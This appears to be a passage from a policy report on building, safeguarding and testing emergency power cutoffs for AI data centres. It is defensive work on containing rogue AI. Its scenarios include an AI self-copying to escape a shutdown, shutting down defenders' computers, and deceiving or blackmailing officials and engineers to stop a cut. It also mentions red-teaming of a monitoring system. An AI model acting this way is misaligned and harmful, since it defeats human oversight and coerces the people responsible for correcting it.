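At present, anyone who wanted to cut power to all the country's AI data centres would have to get past dozens of companies, thousands of breakers and many generators. This fragmentation frustrates officials, but it also protects the sites. A national switch would remove that protection and let anyone with one set of credentials shut down every site. A hostile state could use it at the start of a war, and criminals could demand a ransom not to use it. A political leader could claim an emergency to switch off a company that had offended the government. A rogue AI system could shut down the computers that defenders were using against it.

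All of the human threats have precedents. In December 2015 attackers remotely opened breakers in Ukraine's grid and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. In 2017 intruders got into the emergency shutdown controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. In August 2023 people stopped about 20 trains in Poland by imitating the railway's emergency signal, which had no authentication. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet companies to disconnect most of the country for about five days during protests.

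This objection is right about a central switch. Compare how often people would use the switch well with how often somebody would misuse it. With the symbols from the cost calculation, where f × L is the harm that a useful cut prevents and C is the cost of any cut, the switch does more good than harm if

misuses per useful cut < (f × L − C) ÷ C.

For one 1 GW site, using the earlier illustrative figures of $30 billion and $0.5 billion, the limit is 59 misuses for every useful cut. If a single command cut power to ten such sites and prevented the same harm, C would be $5 billion and the limit would fall to five. An attacker would also choose the worst moment, which raises the cost of misuse. Each site should therefore have its own switch, with no shared password, network or control room that could trip them all.

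Separate switches still add some risk. Today, if attackers open a utility's breakers, the data centre continues on backup power. If they gained control of a switch installed after the UPS, they could cut off the backup power too. A site that runs hospitals' systems may be safer without such a switch.

### Safeguards, and what they cost in time

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a site with staff on duty.

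| Safeguard | What it guards against | Delay before the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Separate authentication, with codes and a channel that people use for nothing else | A forged order | 10 minutes |
| Two-person control | One corrupt, mistaken or deceived official | 5 to 30 minutes |
| Local confirmation, with a key that someone turns on site | Remote attacks, and attacks on many sites at once | 5 minutes, or hours if the staff refuse |
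| Narrow legal triggers | Use against critics or business rivals | 30 minutes or more to assemble the evidence |
| Automatic expiry of the order | A temporary cut that becomes permanent | None |
| Prompt court review | Unlawful use that nobody corrects | None if it follows the cut, hours if it comes first |

The safeguards add at least 50 to 75 minutes if people apply them one after another and the staff cooperate. That delay is reasonable for a power cut but too long to stop a model from copying itself. Disconnecting the network, which is easy to reverse, should therefore need only one authorised person. Participants in the RAND exercises similarly counted isolating suspect data centres among their "no-regret" options, meaning steps worth taking whoever was behind the attack.

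The legal order to cut power can lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a court or a second minister renews it. But the breakers should stay open until a person closes them, so that a hostile system can't predict when the power will return.

Two-person control can fail in the other direction, if one of the two doesn't answer the telephone. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of being unreachable at night and a 5% chance of falling for a false alarm:

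| Who must approve | Chance that nobody can approve a real order | Chance that a deception succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 10% | 5% |
| Two named officials, both required | 19% | 0.25% |
| Any two of four officials | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Any two of four is the best compromise, and many reactors use the same rule for their sensors. The figures assume that the officials make their mistakes independently. If all four read the same falsified report, the chance of a successful deception could be close to 5% again, so at least two officials should get their evidence from different sources.

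### People under pressure

An AI system might use the deception and coercion that Colgan and colleagues warn about, for example by producing a convincing expert opinion that the alarm is false or threatening to publish an engineer's private messages. There would also be pressure from the company, which would warn of lost revenue, and perhaps from a minister who had personally announced the data centre.

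The scenario in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) included that last problem. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had funded a fictional model, FlowGPT, that criminals were using for cyberattacks. To act against the developer, they had to admit a governance failure and damage a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks, so they depended on the developer's assessment. Without thresholds agreed in advance, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

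Decision rules help because they replace an argument with a few facts to check. For example:

1. If records from two victims lead to the same hall, the duty officer disconnects its network.
2. If the operator can't explain the activity within 30 minutes, the officer calls the four people who can approve a power cut.
3. If the attacks continue, or if staff can't confirm that the network is off, any two of them can order the cut.
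4. Nobody cancels an order because of a call or message they received. They call back on a number they already have.

An official who follows such a rule is harder to talk out of it, and easier to defend if the alarm turns out to be false. Engineers should also have an agreed word to signal that they are under duress.

The thresholds have to be low enough to leave time to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a severity scale on which level 5 means corrective measures no longer work and few containment options remain. If the rules allowed a power cut only at level 5, it would come too late. The institute expects loss of control to develop gradually, which would let officials prepare the cut at a lower level and carry it out at a higher one.

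### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

The RAND exercises in spring 2025 came closest to addressing a shutdown. Each run took two hours and had at least ten participants, including current and former American officials. The simulated cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles through hijacked vehicles, robots and infrastructure, and the participants learned only in the second half that AI agents were responsible. They wanted to shut down particular systems but didn't know which ones, or whether the government could do it. They asked for secure communications, a plan written before the crisis and a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug.

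Other exercises have concentrated on decisions and cyber defence:

- The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which players had ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company.
- The US Army held a cyber wargame with technology executives, set in 2027. According to Breaking Defense, it led the Army to consider giving defensive AI agents more autonomy in wartime than in peacetime.
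- AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were rehearsing rogue-AI attacks on finance, telecommunications, power and water, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reported in October 2026.
- Singapore's national exercise in November 2026 set human defenders against hundreds of AI agents that could take over a simulated network within hours, according to Kong (2026), in *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time*.

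EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that the G7 countries also intend to rehearse AI risks to finance but haven't set a date. None of the published accounts of past exercises describes anyone turning a key, stopping a generator or measuring how long a data hall took to lose power. Those exercises are good evidence that officials would hesitate, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the equipment would work.

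### From a table-top to a dark hall

A testing programme can start with inexpensive tests and move to riskier ones only when the previous stage has worked. Sobel's amendment would have required regular drills but left their content to ministers. The targets here are suggestions.

| Stage | What people do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Table-top | Officials, the operator and the utility talk through one named site | A decision within 60 minutes |
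| 2. Night call-out | A duty officer contacts every site without warning, and some of the orders are forgeries | 95% of sites answer within 15 minutes, and none obeys a forgery |
| 3. Walk-through | Staff go to each control and explain what they would do, without touching it | They find every control on the list |
| 4. Test before opening | Engineers trip a new hall that contains electric heaters instead of computers | Every breaker opens, and no generator restores the power |
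| 5. Live cut | Staff cut the network and then the power to one working hall | Dark within 10 minutes of the authenticated order, with no effect next door |

Builders already use heaters to test the electrical systems of new data centres, so the fourth stage would add little cost. A live cut would cost more but is still affordable. At the contract prices for AI computing, four hours without a 10 MW hall would cost between $45,000 and $183,000, and the operator could combine the test with planned maintenance.

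The most useful measure is the time from the authenticated order to a reading of zero on the computers' side of the UPS. Inspectors should also record how many sites they reached, how many servers stayed on, how long the restart took and how often a switch tripped by mistake. Even if each switch tripped by mistake only once in 100 years, 500 sites would have an average of five false trips a year.

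A few successful tests are weak evidence that a switch is reliable. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, operators can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. Showing a failure rate below 10% therefore takes 30 tests without a failure, and showing one below 1% takes 300. A single site testing twice a year would need 15 years to complete 30 tests, so operators with the same design should pool their results. An independent team should also try to defeat the switch. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

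Drills can cause accidents. On 13 January 2018 an employee in Hawaii mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a missile warning to the state. Officials took 38 minutes to correct it. One person could send the alert alone, and the exercise message included the words "this is not a drill". Test orders for a data centre should carry codes that can't open a real breaker.

### Preparing without a new switch

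A government that rejects a switch, as Britain's has, can still do most of the first three stages because they need no new equipment. The largest recurring cost would be keeping a duty officer at one desk around the clock, which takes five or six people, or roughly half a million pounds a year at £90,000 each.

The government could also ask operators to label the breakers that feed AI halls, keep a printed wiring diagram at the entrance and test any emergency power-off buttons they already have. Shamir and colleagues found that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage over what developers tell them. Funding and procurement contracts could also require companies to answer emergency calls and join drills. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on AI security incidents that were meant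 to inform a playbook for cooperation between government and industry. Officials could add a chapter on shutting down a data centre, with the names of the people who would do it.
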